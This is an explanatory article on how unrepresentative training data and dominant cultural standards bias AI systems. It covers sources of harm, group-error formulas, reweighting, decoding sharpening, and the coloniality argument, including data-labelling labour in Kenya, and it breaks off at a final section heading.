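# Bias from unrepresentative training data and the reproduction of dominant cultural standards in AI

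## What unrepresentative data and dominant standards mean

Most AI systems learn from examples. Engineers gather a large collection of text, images, sound or records of user behaviour, called the training data. A program then adjusts a model, which is in effect a very long list of numbers, until it reproduces the patterns in the data. Training data are unrepresentative when the shares of groups, places or languages in them differ markedly from the shares among the people the system serves. For example, an assistant with users in every country would have unrepresentative training data if it learned mainly from American web pages.

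Critics say that AI systems trained on unrepresentative data work worse for people who are underrepresented in that data. They also say that these systems reproduce a dominant cultural standard by treating a powerful group's norms, tastes or values as normal for everyone. Psychology has a similar problem because its research subjects come mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and writers on AI have adopted the label.

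The word "bias" has two meanings that are often confused. In a 2017 keynote reported by Gizmodo, the researcher Kate Crawford pointed out that the word has a mathematical meaning in machine learning, where it refers to errors of estimation or samples that over- or under-represent a population. In ordinary speech it means unfair treatment. A sample can be unbiased in the mathematical sense and still lead to an unfair system.

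### From a web page to an answer

A dataset is a collection of items in a form that a program can read. Some datasets contain only items, such as web pages, while others pair each item with a label, such as a photograph with the word "bread". The following example traces an invented post from a Nigerian food blog through the making of a chat assistant to show how a skew gets in. The post is about akara, the bean fritters that many Nigerians eat in the morning.

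In the first step, data collection, a crawler (a program that follows links from page to page) finds a blog about akara only if other sites link to it. Much of what people know about akara never reached the web because they pass it on in kitchens, often in Yoruba or Hausa. A group's allocation is the share of a dataset that comes from that group, and it can be tiny before anyone has made a deliberate choice about it.

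Developers then discard much of the data they have collected, often using a quality filter, which is an automatic rule or model for selecting what to keep. The filter may score pages by how closely they resemble a trusted text, such as an encyclopedia. A chatty post in Nigerian English can therefore score badly even when nothing is wrong with it.

People who label data rely on what they know. Someone who has never seen akara may tag a photograph of it "doughnut". The researcher Maarten Sap told Fortune (2019) that workers who had marked tweets as offensive or not "just didn't know the context".

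Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it uses broad web-scale data. The language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and each passage slightly changes its parameters, so ten thousand passages about pancakes change them more than five about akara. The model's size and the measure of error it minimises, both chosen by the developers, also affect how much of the rare material it retains.

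Post-training is later training on example answers, preferences or rewards, and it shapes how the model responds. Suppose the raters comparing two answers about breakfast mostly grew up eating toast. They will probably prefer the answer that sounds right to them, and the model will shift towards it even if it learned plenty about akara in earlier training.

By the time people use the assistant, the company may have tested it only in English or set it up to assume an American user. If the company trains the next version on records of conversations, the users who got poor answers and left are missing from those records. A recommender system, software that ranks songs, videos, news or products for each user, is built around this feedback loop because it learns from people's choices among the things it previously showed them.

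### Two ways to get breakfast wrong

A user in Lagos asks the finished assistant how to stop akara soaking up oil. The assistant mistakes akara for a kind of fish and gives useless advice. A user in Ohio asks the same about doughnuts and gets a good answer. If this happens regularly, there is a performance gap, which is a difference in error rate between groups on the same task. Anyone who knows both dishes can mark the answers right or wrong.

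A user asks an assistant what a typical breakfast is, without naming a country, and the assistant lists eggs, toast, cereal and coffee. It is hard to point to an error, because people do eat all of these. A model's default answer is the one it gives when a request names no culture or place. Here, the default answer presents one country's meal as the typical breakfast.

An AI assistant could know Nigerian cooking well and still suggest eggs and toast whenever someone asks for a breakfast idea. Another could ask where the user lives and then give a wrong recipe for akara. More data on Nigerian food should help with the recipe, but it may not change the default suggestion. Even in a dataset exactly proportional to the world's population, one breakfast would be the most common, and a model that always suggested it would leave out everyone who eats something else. Researchers call this amplification,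 meaning that the output is more imbalanced than the data. It is also less clear what a good default would be than what a correct recipe is. Listing breakfasts from ten countries is tiresome for someone who wanted one idea for tomorrow, and guessing a user's country from a name or a spelling has obvious problems.

### Where the harm comes from

Suresh and Guttag (2019) begin *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* with a story about two colleagues. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and sees that it misses more of them in women. She retrains it with more records of women who had heart attacks, and it improves. Her co-worker builds a model that predicts from a CV whether a candidate will suit a job, and it favours men. He also adds data on many more women, but the model's behaviour doesn't change.

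The heart-attack model had what Suresh and Guttag call representation bias, which occurs when a sample under-represents part of the population and the model then generalises badly to that part. Developers may have sampled the wrong population, as when they take data from Boston and use the model in Indianapolis. They may have sampled unevenly, as when hospital records of a disease cover only the people ill enough to come in. Or the group may be small, which is easy to overlook. If pregnant people make up 5 per cent of a population, they also make up 5 per cent of a strictly representative sample, but the model may still have too few examples to serve them well. A formula relates a group's error to its number of examples.

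The hiring model had measurement bias because its labels were ratings that people had given to candidates, and those ratings were a poor measure of ability. Every additional record had the same distortion.

Historical bias is a pattern that records the world accurately but carries over an existing inequality or one group's standard. An earlier version of the framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), uses image search as an example. In 2018 women led 5 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, but that figure cannot settle whether 5 per cent of the pictures for "CEO" should show women. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes this kind of judgement part of its definition, under which historical bias exists when a variable that matters for the task depends on a sensitive characteristic and "in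 principle it should not". People who disagree about the principle will disagree about whether there is anything to correct.

Which term fits the breakfast case depends on what the developers meant the data to represent. If English-language food writing does focus on eggs and toast, a faithful sample of it accurately represents that writing but not what people eat around the world.

Suresh and Guttag list four more sources, all of them later in the process:

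- Aggregation bias: developers fit a single model to groups for whom the same input means different things. A line that reads as a threat to an outsider may be a lyric by a local rapper.
- Learning bias: a modelling choice, such as shrinking the model to save memory, widens a gap that the data had opened.
- Evaluation bias: the benchmark, the standard set of test items, leaves out the same people as the training data, so nobody notices the failures.
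- Deployment bias: people use a system for something other than its purpose, as when a court takes a score for the risk of reoffending and uses it to set the length of a sentence.

They also write the process as a chain of functions. A sampling function *s* draws the sample from the target population, and two further functions, *r* and *t*, turn what one wants to know into features and labels that one can record. Collecting more data changes only *s*. That helps with representation bias if *r* and *t* are sound, but not with the hiring model, where the fault was in *t*. More of the same data will not remove historical bias either, because that bias is in the population itself. Developers can sometimes counter it by deliberately over-sampling some groups so that the sample no longer mirrors the population.

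### Who gets the loan, and who is in the picture

The consequences differ in kind as well. In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach separated allocative harm, where a system withholds opportunities or resources from a group, from representational harm, where it stigmatises or stereotypes a group. A bank's model that turns down good borrowers from one district does allocative harm. An image generator that draws every doctor as a man does representational harm, even if no woman loses a job by it. (A harm of allocation has no connection with a group's allocation in a dataset. The field uses one word for both.)

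Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, stress that a representational harm damages the standing of a whole group, and so harms all its members, whoever is in the picture. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) adds that allocative harms are transactional, while representational harms affect beliefs slowly and often cause allocative ones. This makes representational harms hard to study, since a refused loan leaves a record but a slight shift in belief over years of looking at pictures mostly doesn't. Loose definitions add to the difficulty and, according to *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), have led to invalid measuring instruments and ineffective fixes.

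The breakfast assistant fits this pair of categories only in part. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani et al., 2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, puts performance gaps in a separate category, quality-of-service harm. The assistant's default answer of eggs and toast is closest to the review's category of erasure, in which people or things associated with a group are systematically absent or under-represented. Calling that answer a harm takes more argument than calling a wrongly refused loan a harm. One such answer does little harm to anyone, so the argument depends on repetition across very many answers and users.

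### The quarrel over PULSE

A dispute on Twitter in June 2020 involved many of these distinctions, though few of the participants used the terms. It concerned *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), a tool for turning a blurry photograph of a face into a sharp one. Many different sharp faces produce the same blurry image when shrunk, so no program can determine which was the original. PULSE searches the faces that another model, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that matches the input when shrunk. StyleGAN was trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

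On 20 June a Twitter user fed the tool a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama, and it returned an image of a white man. Synced (2020) reported that Brad Wyble of Penn State University cited the image as a sign of the dangers of bias in AI. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, answered, "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." He wrote that the Flickr-Faces-HQ dataset contained mainly white people, and that if the same system were trained on a dataset from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's work on AI ethics, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

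LeCun then posted a 17-tweet thread that ended with a call for unemotional discussion. Many researchers thought this was a condescending way to address Gebru, a Black woman and an expert on the subject. VentureBeat reported that LeCun later expressed admiration for her work, and that Facebook's head of AI, Jerome Pesenti, apologised for how the conversation had escalated.

LeCun and Gebru disagreed less on the substance than their public dispute suggested. In his thread, reproduced in Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient (2020), LeCun names five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the architecture of the model, the objective function and the deployment. His claim was narrower than his first tweet. He argued that data is the main source of bias in modern networks because they learn their features from raw input, and that the data were to blame in the case of PULSE. As a remedy,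 he proposed showing the network each category equally often during training. One critic replied that this was a choice about the algorithm. Gebru's objection went beyond technical causes. "Fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math," she had said in a conference tutorial that urged engineers to look at how people use computer vision to marginalise others, a problem that a balanced set of faces does not address.

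Even the narrow claim about PULSE is less certain than it looks. The artist Mario Klingemann got more non-white faces from the same StyleGAN by starting the search at different random points, according to an article from The Verge preserved in the AI Incident Database. Menon and colleagues also tried many random starts, and search regions of different sizes, but saw no effect. They mostly blame StyleGAN, which generates white faces far more often than others. StyleGAN's bias may not come entirely from its training data, because generators of this type can neglect rare kinds of face that their data did contain. Menon and colleagues allow that this may have made the bias worse.

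A small calculation in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the role of the method. Suppose 80 per cent of the animals are dogs and 20 per cent are cats, and a cat is at most twice as likely as a dog to produce any given blurred image. The probability that the animal is a dog is then at least 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds, so a program designed to be right as often as possible will draw a dog every time. If the program instead picks at random according to the probabilities, cats appear in their proper share without any change to the data. It can only restore the share it learned, though, so a collection with hardly any cats would still be a problem. LeCun's Senegalese thought experiment fits this account well, since the data determine which group is in the majority and the method affects how often other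 groups appear in the output.

Suresh and Guttag discussed the tweet when they revised their framework in 2021. They objected that it "treats data as a static artifact divorced from the process that produced it", but did not call it false. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, Hooker (2021) argues that if model design contributes to the harm, changing the design may be less work than comprehensive data collection. Drawing on Hooker, *Bias in the Machine* states that developers can rebalance a dataset only if they know in advance which characteristics matter and have reliable labels for them throughout the dataset.

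### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Whether the data alone are at fault is partly an empirical question, and some methods are much better suited to answering it than others. Mathematical theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether real systems satisfy them. Historical arguments, such as the claim that skewed data continue colonial relations, address why the data look as they do. Dataset counts show who is represented and in what numbers. None of these methods measures what a model does. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers have to change the data, hold everything else fixed and retrain the model. Because retraining is expensive, these experiments tend to be run on smaller models than the ones people use.

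Tests of finished systems can find performance gaps between countries, incomes, accents or languages, but usually can't show which stage of the process caused them. In value questionnaires, researchers ask a language model survey questions and compare its answers with those of people in various countries. The results are evidence about the model's default answers only if the options it selects predict what it writes elsewhere. Experiments with users are needed to test whether any of this changes people, and representational harm depends heavily on whether it does. Studies of recommender systems can track how what the software shows and what people choose affect each other. A case report from a product shows that a failure happened at least once, but not how often it happens.

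Auditing and curation are two ways to act on such findings. An audit is a structured test of a dataset or system for differences between groups, and curation is deciding what to collect, keep, weight, label and document in a dataset. An audit can find a gap without narrowing it, and a more balanced dataset may not produce a better model, so judging either practice requires comparing systems before and after it is applied.

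## How a shortage of examples becomes errors and one-sided answers

Training repeatedly adjusts a model to lower its average loss over a dataset. The loss on one example is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the recorded answer. A small group has little weight in the average. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 100 of them from one group, and some change to the model would lower the loss by 0.01 on each of the other 9,900 and raise it by 0.5 on each of the 100. The change would take 99 off the total loss and add 50, so the training program would make it.

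Large neural networks can often avoid this trade because they have enough parameters to fit every example, but they may still learn too little from the small group's few examples to handle new ones well. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell blond hair from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. The network correctly classified at least 99.9 per cent of the training photographs in every group. On new photographs, its accuracy was 94.8 per cent overall but 41.1 per cent in its worst group.

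### The error of a small group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error falls as examples accumulate. The error of group g is approximately

σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups. The constant σ (sigma) sets how much the group's error depends on its own examples, and the exponent p sets how quickly that part of the error shrinks as their number grows. The constant τ (tau) and the exponent q do the same for the whole dataset, since a model learns some things, such as grammar, from everybody's examples. The constant δ (delta) is the error that remains no matter how much data there is.

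For illustration, if σ = τ = 1, p = q = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and the dataset has 10,000 examples, the first term is 1/√n_g. A group with 100 examples has an error of 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.16, and the other group, with 9,900, has an error of about 0.07. If each group has 5,000 examples, both errors are about 0.074.

| Examples from the small and large group | Error, small group | Error, large group |
|---|---|---|
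| 100 and 9,900 | 0.160 | 0.070 |
| 400 and 9,600 | 0.110 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 and 9,000 | 0.092 | 0.071 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.074 | 0.074 |

The first swaps bring most of the benefit. Replacing 300 of the large group's examples with 300 from the small group removes more than half of the gap and worsens the large group's result by less than 0.0002.

The number of examples from the small group matters here, rather than their share of the dataset. If developers add 990,000 examples, all from the large group, the small group's error falls only from 0.16 to 0.151. If they add the same number but keep the small group at 1 per cent, it has 10,000 examples and an error of 0.061, against 0.052 for the large group. So a bigger dataset can narrow the gap without becoming more balanced, provided the small group's examples increase with the rest.

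A proportional sample is not the best one even for the average user. Rolf and colleagues prove that when two groups differ only in size, the split with the lowest average error across the population gives the smaller group more than its population share. If pregnant people make up 5 per cent of the population, they should make up about 12 per cent of the dataset when p, the exponent that describes how fast error falls as a group's examples increase, is 0.5.

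The formula fits real data only roughly. Rolf and colleagues estimated its constants on five datasets and got very different values. For pictures of animals and vehicles, p was about 0.5 and the total size of the dataset hardly mattered. For women in American census data used to predict income, p was 0.018. At that value, ten times as many examples would shrink the first term by about 4 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at p = 0.5. Quite different constants can fit the same results, so the individual estimates are not very reliable.

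In one case, contrary to the formula, extra data made a model worse. Of its 16,965 training images of skin lesions, 7,401 came from one study that contained only benign lesions. On images from the other studies, the model's chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one rose from 0.890 to 0.905 when it was trained without that study.

Training on one language can likewise help or interfere with learning another. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), which covers 774 training experiments, replaces the count of examples with a weighted sum of text in the language itself, text in a few related or frequent companion languages, and all other text. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and a shared script helped considerably, but Urdu and Pashto suffered interference from every other language tested. Repeating scarce text can only partly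 replace finding more, because the formula caps the value of repetition at a fixed multiple of the unique text. The curves for Hindi and Swahili show these diminishing returns.

Improvement may also be sudden. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and trained small language models on the mixture. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographies when they made up a quarter of the text or less, but recall began to climb above 30 per cent. At 20 per cent, recall stayed near zero even after the model had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times. The researchers' explanation is that a model with limited capacity uses it where it lowers the average loss most, so it does not store facts that are rarer than some threshold. Larger models have lower thresholds,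 so a small model may fail to learn facts about akara that a large one would learn from the same data.

### Making the few examples count for more

Collecting data is slow, so developers often adjust the training instead. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the dataset. A group with 10 per cent of the population and 1 per cent of the data gets a weight of 10. If it has 1 per cent of both, the weight is 1 and nothing changes. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of the group with the highest average loss, instead of the average across the whole dataset.

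Neither method adds information. One hundred examples with a weight of 10 contribute as much to the total as 1,000 examples would, but an unusual example also counts ten times. The estimate of the group's loss is therefore about three times as noisy as it would be with 1,000 real examples. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that dividing the same number of examples differently among the groups, with new weights to match, can give an estimate with the same expected value and less noise, unless the original weights already suit the amount of variation within each group.

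The experiments agree with the proof. Both methods helped most when one group was nearly absent, and their advantage shrank as the split between groups approached the best one. Group DRO lowered group errors more than weighting, which made little difference on two of the datasets and increased the error on a third, a collection of book reviews.

Reweighting can fail in large networks. Once a network fits all its training examples, every loss is close to zero, and multiplying a loss by ten still leaves it close to zero. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that a broad class of reweighting methods leaves such networks close to where ordinary training would have left them. Sagawa and colleagues had seen this happen with the celebrity photographs, where group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1 per cent on the worst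 group. (On a set of bird photographs, group DRO did better, with 76.9 per cent against 60.0.) They then penalised large parameters so heavily that the network could no longer fit every example. With that penalty, group DRO reached 86.7 per cent on the worst group of celebrities, while ordinary training reached only 37.8. Overall accuracy with group DRO was 93.5 per cent. The method can work very well, but only with the right settings, and Zhai and colleagues found that a small penalty does not help.

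Over-sampling, which shows the model the same scarce examples more often, has a similar weakness. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, tried it on pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Accuracy in the worst group was 38 per cent before over-sampling and 37 per cent after. Their results also cast doubt on equal numbers as a target. They tried 343 mixes of groups on each of four datasets, and many unequal mixes did as well as the equal one.

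### Groups that gain nothing from more examples

The calculations above assume that a group needs examples of its own, but sometimes it doesn't. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models on datasets of fixed size, raising one group's share in steps from 0 to 100 per cent. They used chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and handwritten digits, and divided each dataset into two groups in many different ways. They then fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share of the training data. A slope of 0.1 means that a group's accuracy is about 10 percentage points higher when all the examples come from it than when none do.

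On the three real-world datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table shows some of them, averaged over the two groups in each pair.

| Data and how it was divided | Slope, whole model retrained | Slope, last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Skin images, by source of the image | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Comments, by mention of sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Skin images, by sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
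| Comments, by mention of race | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| X-rays, by angle of view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| X-rays, by sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| X-rays, by race | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Skin images, at random | −0.010 | −0.001 |

The random split is a useful baseline because a slope of that size can evidently arise by chance. By that standard, adding more images of women or of men did not measurably improve the X-ray model. Neither scarcity in the original training data nor poor initial performance reliably explained which groups gained more.

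Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to how far apart the groups lie inside the model. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer decides from that list alone. In their digit experiment, models had to classify red and green digits as odd or even. A model trained only on red digits still works on green ones, because colour has no bearing on the answer. A model trained only on digits below five does badly on the rest, because it has to recognise a 7 to classify it as odd. In the representation, low and high digits formed separate clusters, but red and green digits did not.

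They also prove a limit on how much a group's accuracy can change when the last layer is trained on a different mix of the groups. The limit is lower when the two groups' representations are more alike, comparing only items with the same correct label. The distance between the two distributions of representations is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If two last layers are trained on different mixes, their accuracies on either group can differ by at most twice that distance, plus the difference in their overall accuracy. For example, if the distance is 0.03 and overall accuracy differs by 0.01, changing the mix can change a group's accuracy by at most 0.07.

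This is only an upper limit, and often a high one. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17, which allows a change of 0.34. Groups that lie far apart might still not need their own examples. The evidence for the stronger claim, that separation predicts how much a group will gain, is a set of correlations, which ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers retrained whole models or trained them from scratch. They also forced one model to keep its groups closer together, and the slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00, but it was small to begin with.

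This makes the formula of Rolf and colleagues hard to use but doesn't refute it, since the formula covers a group that gains nothing as the case where σ is zero. When Alloula and colleagues fitted the formula to the two sexes in the X-ray data, they estimated τ at about 3,000, with a standard deviation of nearly 14,000.

None of these experiments tested cultural knowledge. Recipes are probably more like the digits than the colours, since a model cannot work out how to fry akara from pages about pancakes, but a skill such as adding up a shopping bill may well carry over.

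### How 70 per cent becomes every time

Suppose 70 per cent of the texts a language model learned from answer the breakfast question with eggs and toast (answer A), and 30 per cent with something else (answer B). In pretraining, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, so a well-trained model gives A a probability of 0.7. The answer users see then depends on how the software picks from those probabilities.

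It can draw at random, usually after an adjustment called temperature. The rule, which *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) sets out, is to raise each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. At temperature 1 nothing changes, and A comes up 70 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, which gives 0.49 for A and 0.09 for B, so A comes up in 0.49/0.58 of the draws, or about 84 per cent. If the software always takes the likeliest answer, known as greedy decoding, A comes up every time. (Real software picks one piece of text at a time. The example treats the whole answer as a single choice.)

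Greedy decoding gives everyone answer A if A has a larger share than any other answer, even if that share is less than half. Moving the data towards balance may not help much. With only two answers, raising B's share from 30 to 49 per cent doesn't change the output, and at 51 per cent everyone gets B.

Developers have good reasons to sharpen probabilities like this. If a question has one right answer, always taking the likeliest option is right most often, as with the image program that drew a dog every time. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, it is right 70 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for sampling at temperature 1 (0.7² + 0.3²). Sharpening also helps with long texts. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that if each step carries a 3 per cent chance of an implausible word, a text of 500 steps is almost certain to contain one, and everything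 after it builds on the mistake. Many systems therefore discard all but the most probable options before sampling. This removes nonsense, but it can also remove answers that are rare but valid, such as an uncommon breakfast.

Post-training can sharpen the probabilities inside the model. When developers train a model towards the answers that raters prefer, they commonly add a penalty of strength β (beta) for drifting from the earlier model. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show that if a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, the best possible model under this objective gives that answer a probability proportional to its old probability times p^(1/β). Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so the raters' shares are raised to the 10th power or higher. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that favours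 neither answer, an answer preferred by 80 per cent of raters gets a probability of 99.9999 per cent, and one preferred by 70 per cent gets about 99.98 per cent. Raising the temperature is a poor remedy, because the text soon degrades above 1.

A real training run may stop short of that optimum, and some sharpening is useful. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and much of that was probably random error, which a majority vote corrects. But the votes alone don't show whether a rater made a mistake or has a different preference. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) use the term "default collapse" for answers that concentrate on one perspective when the prompt specifies none, and they measured it in models they trained for the purpose.

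Training on example answers does not inherently make a model's answers less varied than the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. If a model assigns a 70 per cent probability to one answer and 30 per cent to another, its answers coincide 58 per cent of the time at temperature 1, and always under greedy decoding. The researchers further trained four language models on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the models had started with typical coincidence rates 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human respondents. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that this mismatch must vanish as the model approaches the distribution it is learning from. However, if the training answers are lopsided,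 a model that matches them perfectly will reproduce the same imbalance.

### Labels and groups that the theory takes for granted

The formula, importance weighting and group DRO all require someone to know which group each example belongs to, but web pages rarely carry that information. Rolf and colleagues also assume that groups do not overlap, whereas people belong to several at once. A coarse division can also hide a problem. Alloula and colleagues warn that if the balance of white and non-white patients makes no difference to a model, this shows only that this particular division is irrelevant, and ethnicity may still matter. Finally, the formula treats every new example as a fresh draw from the group, which ten thousand travel articles about Lagos by visitors would not be.

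The other assumption is that the labels are right. Suppose annotators tag 70 per cent of akara photographs "doughnut". A model can estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points from 100 photographs, and to within half a point from 10,000. More photographs make the estimate more precise, but they don't correct the labels. If the model returns the most likely label, it labels every akara photograph "doughnut". If the same annotators labelled the test photographs, the model scores 70 per cent on akara without having recognised any.

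This is the same measurement bias as in the hiring model, and the formula does not account for it, because it counts errors against the recorded labels. Rolf and colleagues note that where annotation systematically misrepresents a group, choosing the allocation that best predicts those labels does not serve the real goal. A Nigerian cook could correct the tags for akara, but labels such as "polite", "offensive" or "well written" are harder to correct, because annotators may apply their own group's standard consistently and make no identifiable mistake. If people in Ohio rate the comments, adding ten thousand more from Lagos would mostly teach a model what people in Ohio think of them.

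## The argument that skewed data continues colonial relations

The calculations above take as given a dataset with too few examples from Lagos and raters in Ohio who decide which comments are polite. Several writers attribute both to the history of European empire. They argue that empire left a ranking of peoples and kinds of knowledge, and that AI companies now gather, label and profit from data in ways that follow that ranking.

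### Coloniality

The idea comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who published it in Spanish in 1989. The English version, *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* (Quijano, 2007), distinguishes colonialism, which is direct political rule, from coloniality, the social order that this rule created. Most colonies have ended direct rule, but coloniality has outlasted it, and Quijano considers it the most general form of domination in the world today.

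That order concerns both people and knowledge. Colonisers sorted the world's population into "races" and assigned work by race, from wage labour to serfdom and slavery. They suppressed local ways of producing and recording knowledge, while taking whatever was useful to them, especially in mining and agriculture. Later they taught their own culture to some of the people they ruled, who had good reason to want it because it gave access to power. European culture became "a universal cultural model". Europeans treated African art, for example, as something exotic that might inspire a Western artist, not as art equal to their own.

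The colonial argument offers a theory of where the dominant cultural standard came from. It would explain why eggs and toast are called "breakfast" while akara is called "Nigerian breakfast", and it places the cause centuries before anyone collected data from the web.

### From empire to software

Mohamed, Png and Isaac brought the idea into AI research in *Decolonial AI* (2020). Two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper uses "algorithmic coloniality" for the ways algorithms carry on colonial patterns of power, and it borrows a distinction between metropoles, the centres of power, and their peripheries. One of its cases is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection law was weaker there.

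Birhane (2020) argues in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* that corporations now play the role the colonial state once did. Her main concern is that imported software brings its makers' ideas of what counts as a problem and a solution. She gives the example of mammogram screening, which has worked in rich countries. A comparative study found that it does not effectively reduce breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. Physical examination suits them better. Birhane praises a model that a Kenyan researcher and her team built to detect disease in cassava plants, and she does not reject AI, or even Western AI, as such.

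The boldest version of this argument is the theory of data colonialism. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2022) say they mean the term literally. They argue that companies that turn daily life into data for profit are seizing a resource on a scale comparable to the land seizures that began historical colonialism. They think this can happen anywhere, and their *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (2025) applies the thesis to the American government.

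This last thesis by itself gives little reason to expect skewed data. A company that took records from every person on Earth would be the most complete case of data colonialism, but its dataset would be representative. The explanation for the skew has to come from the ranking of peoples and knowledge that Quijano describes.

### Four claims that can come apart

The argument combines several claims, and the evidence for them differs.

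- **Companies from a few rich countries collect and own the data.** Birhane writes that Facebook, Google, Uber and Netflix control much of Africa's digital infrastructure. In 2016 Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of the continent from satellite images, which in her view also gave it authority over what counts as knowledge about Africans.
- **Those countries' languages and categories organise the data.** Counts of languages can test half of this. On categories, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, cite research showing that African content moderators, who decide which posts a platform removes, have to apply guidelines designed for Anglo-Saxon contexts.
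- **People in formerly colonised countries do much of the labelling, on poor terms.** Pidoux and colleagues, who include members of a content moderators' union, found data work in 43 of Africa's 55 countries.
- **The profit goes elsewhere.** The 17 main firms on their map serve mostly North American and European clients. The Dutch research group behind SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) found that these clients hold most of the bargaining power. One technology company accounted for 48 per cent of a labelling firm's profits, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive*, while Amazon had 18 suppliers to choose from. This is evidence about bargaining power, and only indirectly about where the money ends up.

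A Kenyan-owned company could pay Kenyan annotators well and still have them apply American categories, and a model trained on their labels would give answers that are just as American. Conversely, underpaying annotators is unjust even if every label is perfect. The claim about languages and categories bears most directly on what a model produces.

### Labelling work at Sama

Sama is a data annotation company with more than 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford, scored it 3 out of 10 for working conditions after examining documents, meeting managers and interviewing 32 workers.

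Sama pays above the legal minimum, and it raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings (about $238) a month in August 2025. It describes this as a living wage, but its calculation of food costs excludes dependants. Workers in both countries described living hand to mouth, and some relied on loans. Nobody has a permanent contract, even after several years of service. Between contracts, workers may wait on "the bench", without wages or benefits, for a renewal that may not come. One worker said managers answered requests for better pay or shorter hours with "You have a choice; you can quit."

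The score has limitations because Sama did not give the researchers access to its sites or let them survey all its staff. They instead recruited participants through unions, other contacts and a public call, which may have attracted people with complaints. Fairwork doesn't aim for a representative sample, and it withholds a point when evidence is missing, even though the company may comply. Sama's 2023 score of 5 was based partly on 24 promises, seven of which Fairwork could not later confirm. The fall to 3 therefore does not mean that conditions got worse, and Fairwork found that some had improved. During the second assessment, Sama made or promised 22 more changes, such as paying for compulsory meetings.

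Like Sama's critics in that sample, former moderators at an unnamed American outsourcing firm in Nairobi described the bench in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026). One of them had spent months at a time without pay.

Fairwork did not assess the quality of the labels. Short contracts could plausibly affect it, since a worker whose contract ends next month has little reason to tell a client that its categories don't fit the pictures. Another study would have to measure how often that happens.

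### Could market size explain the same facts?

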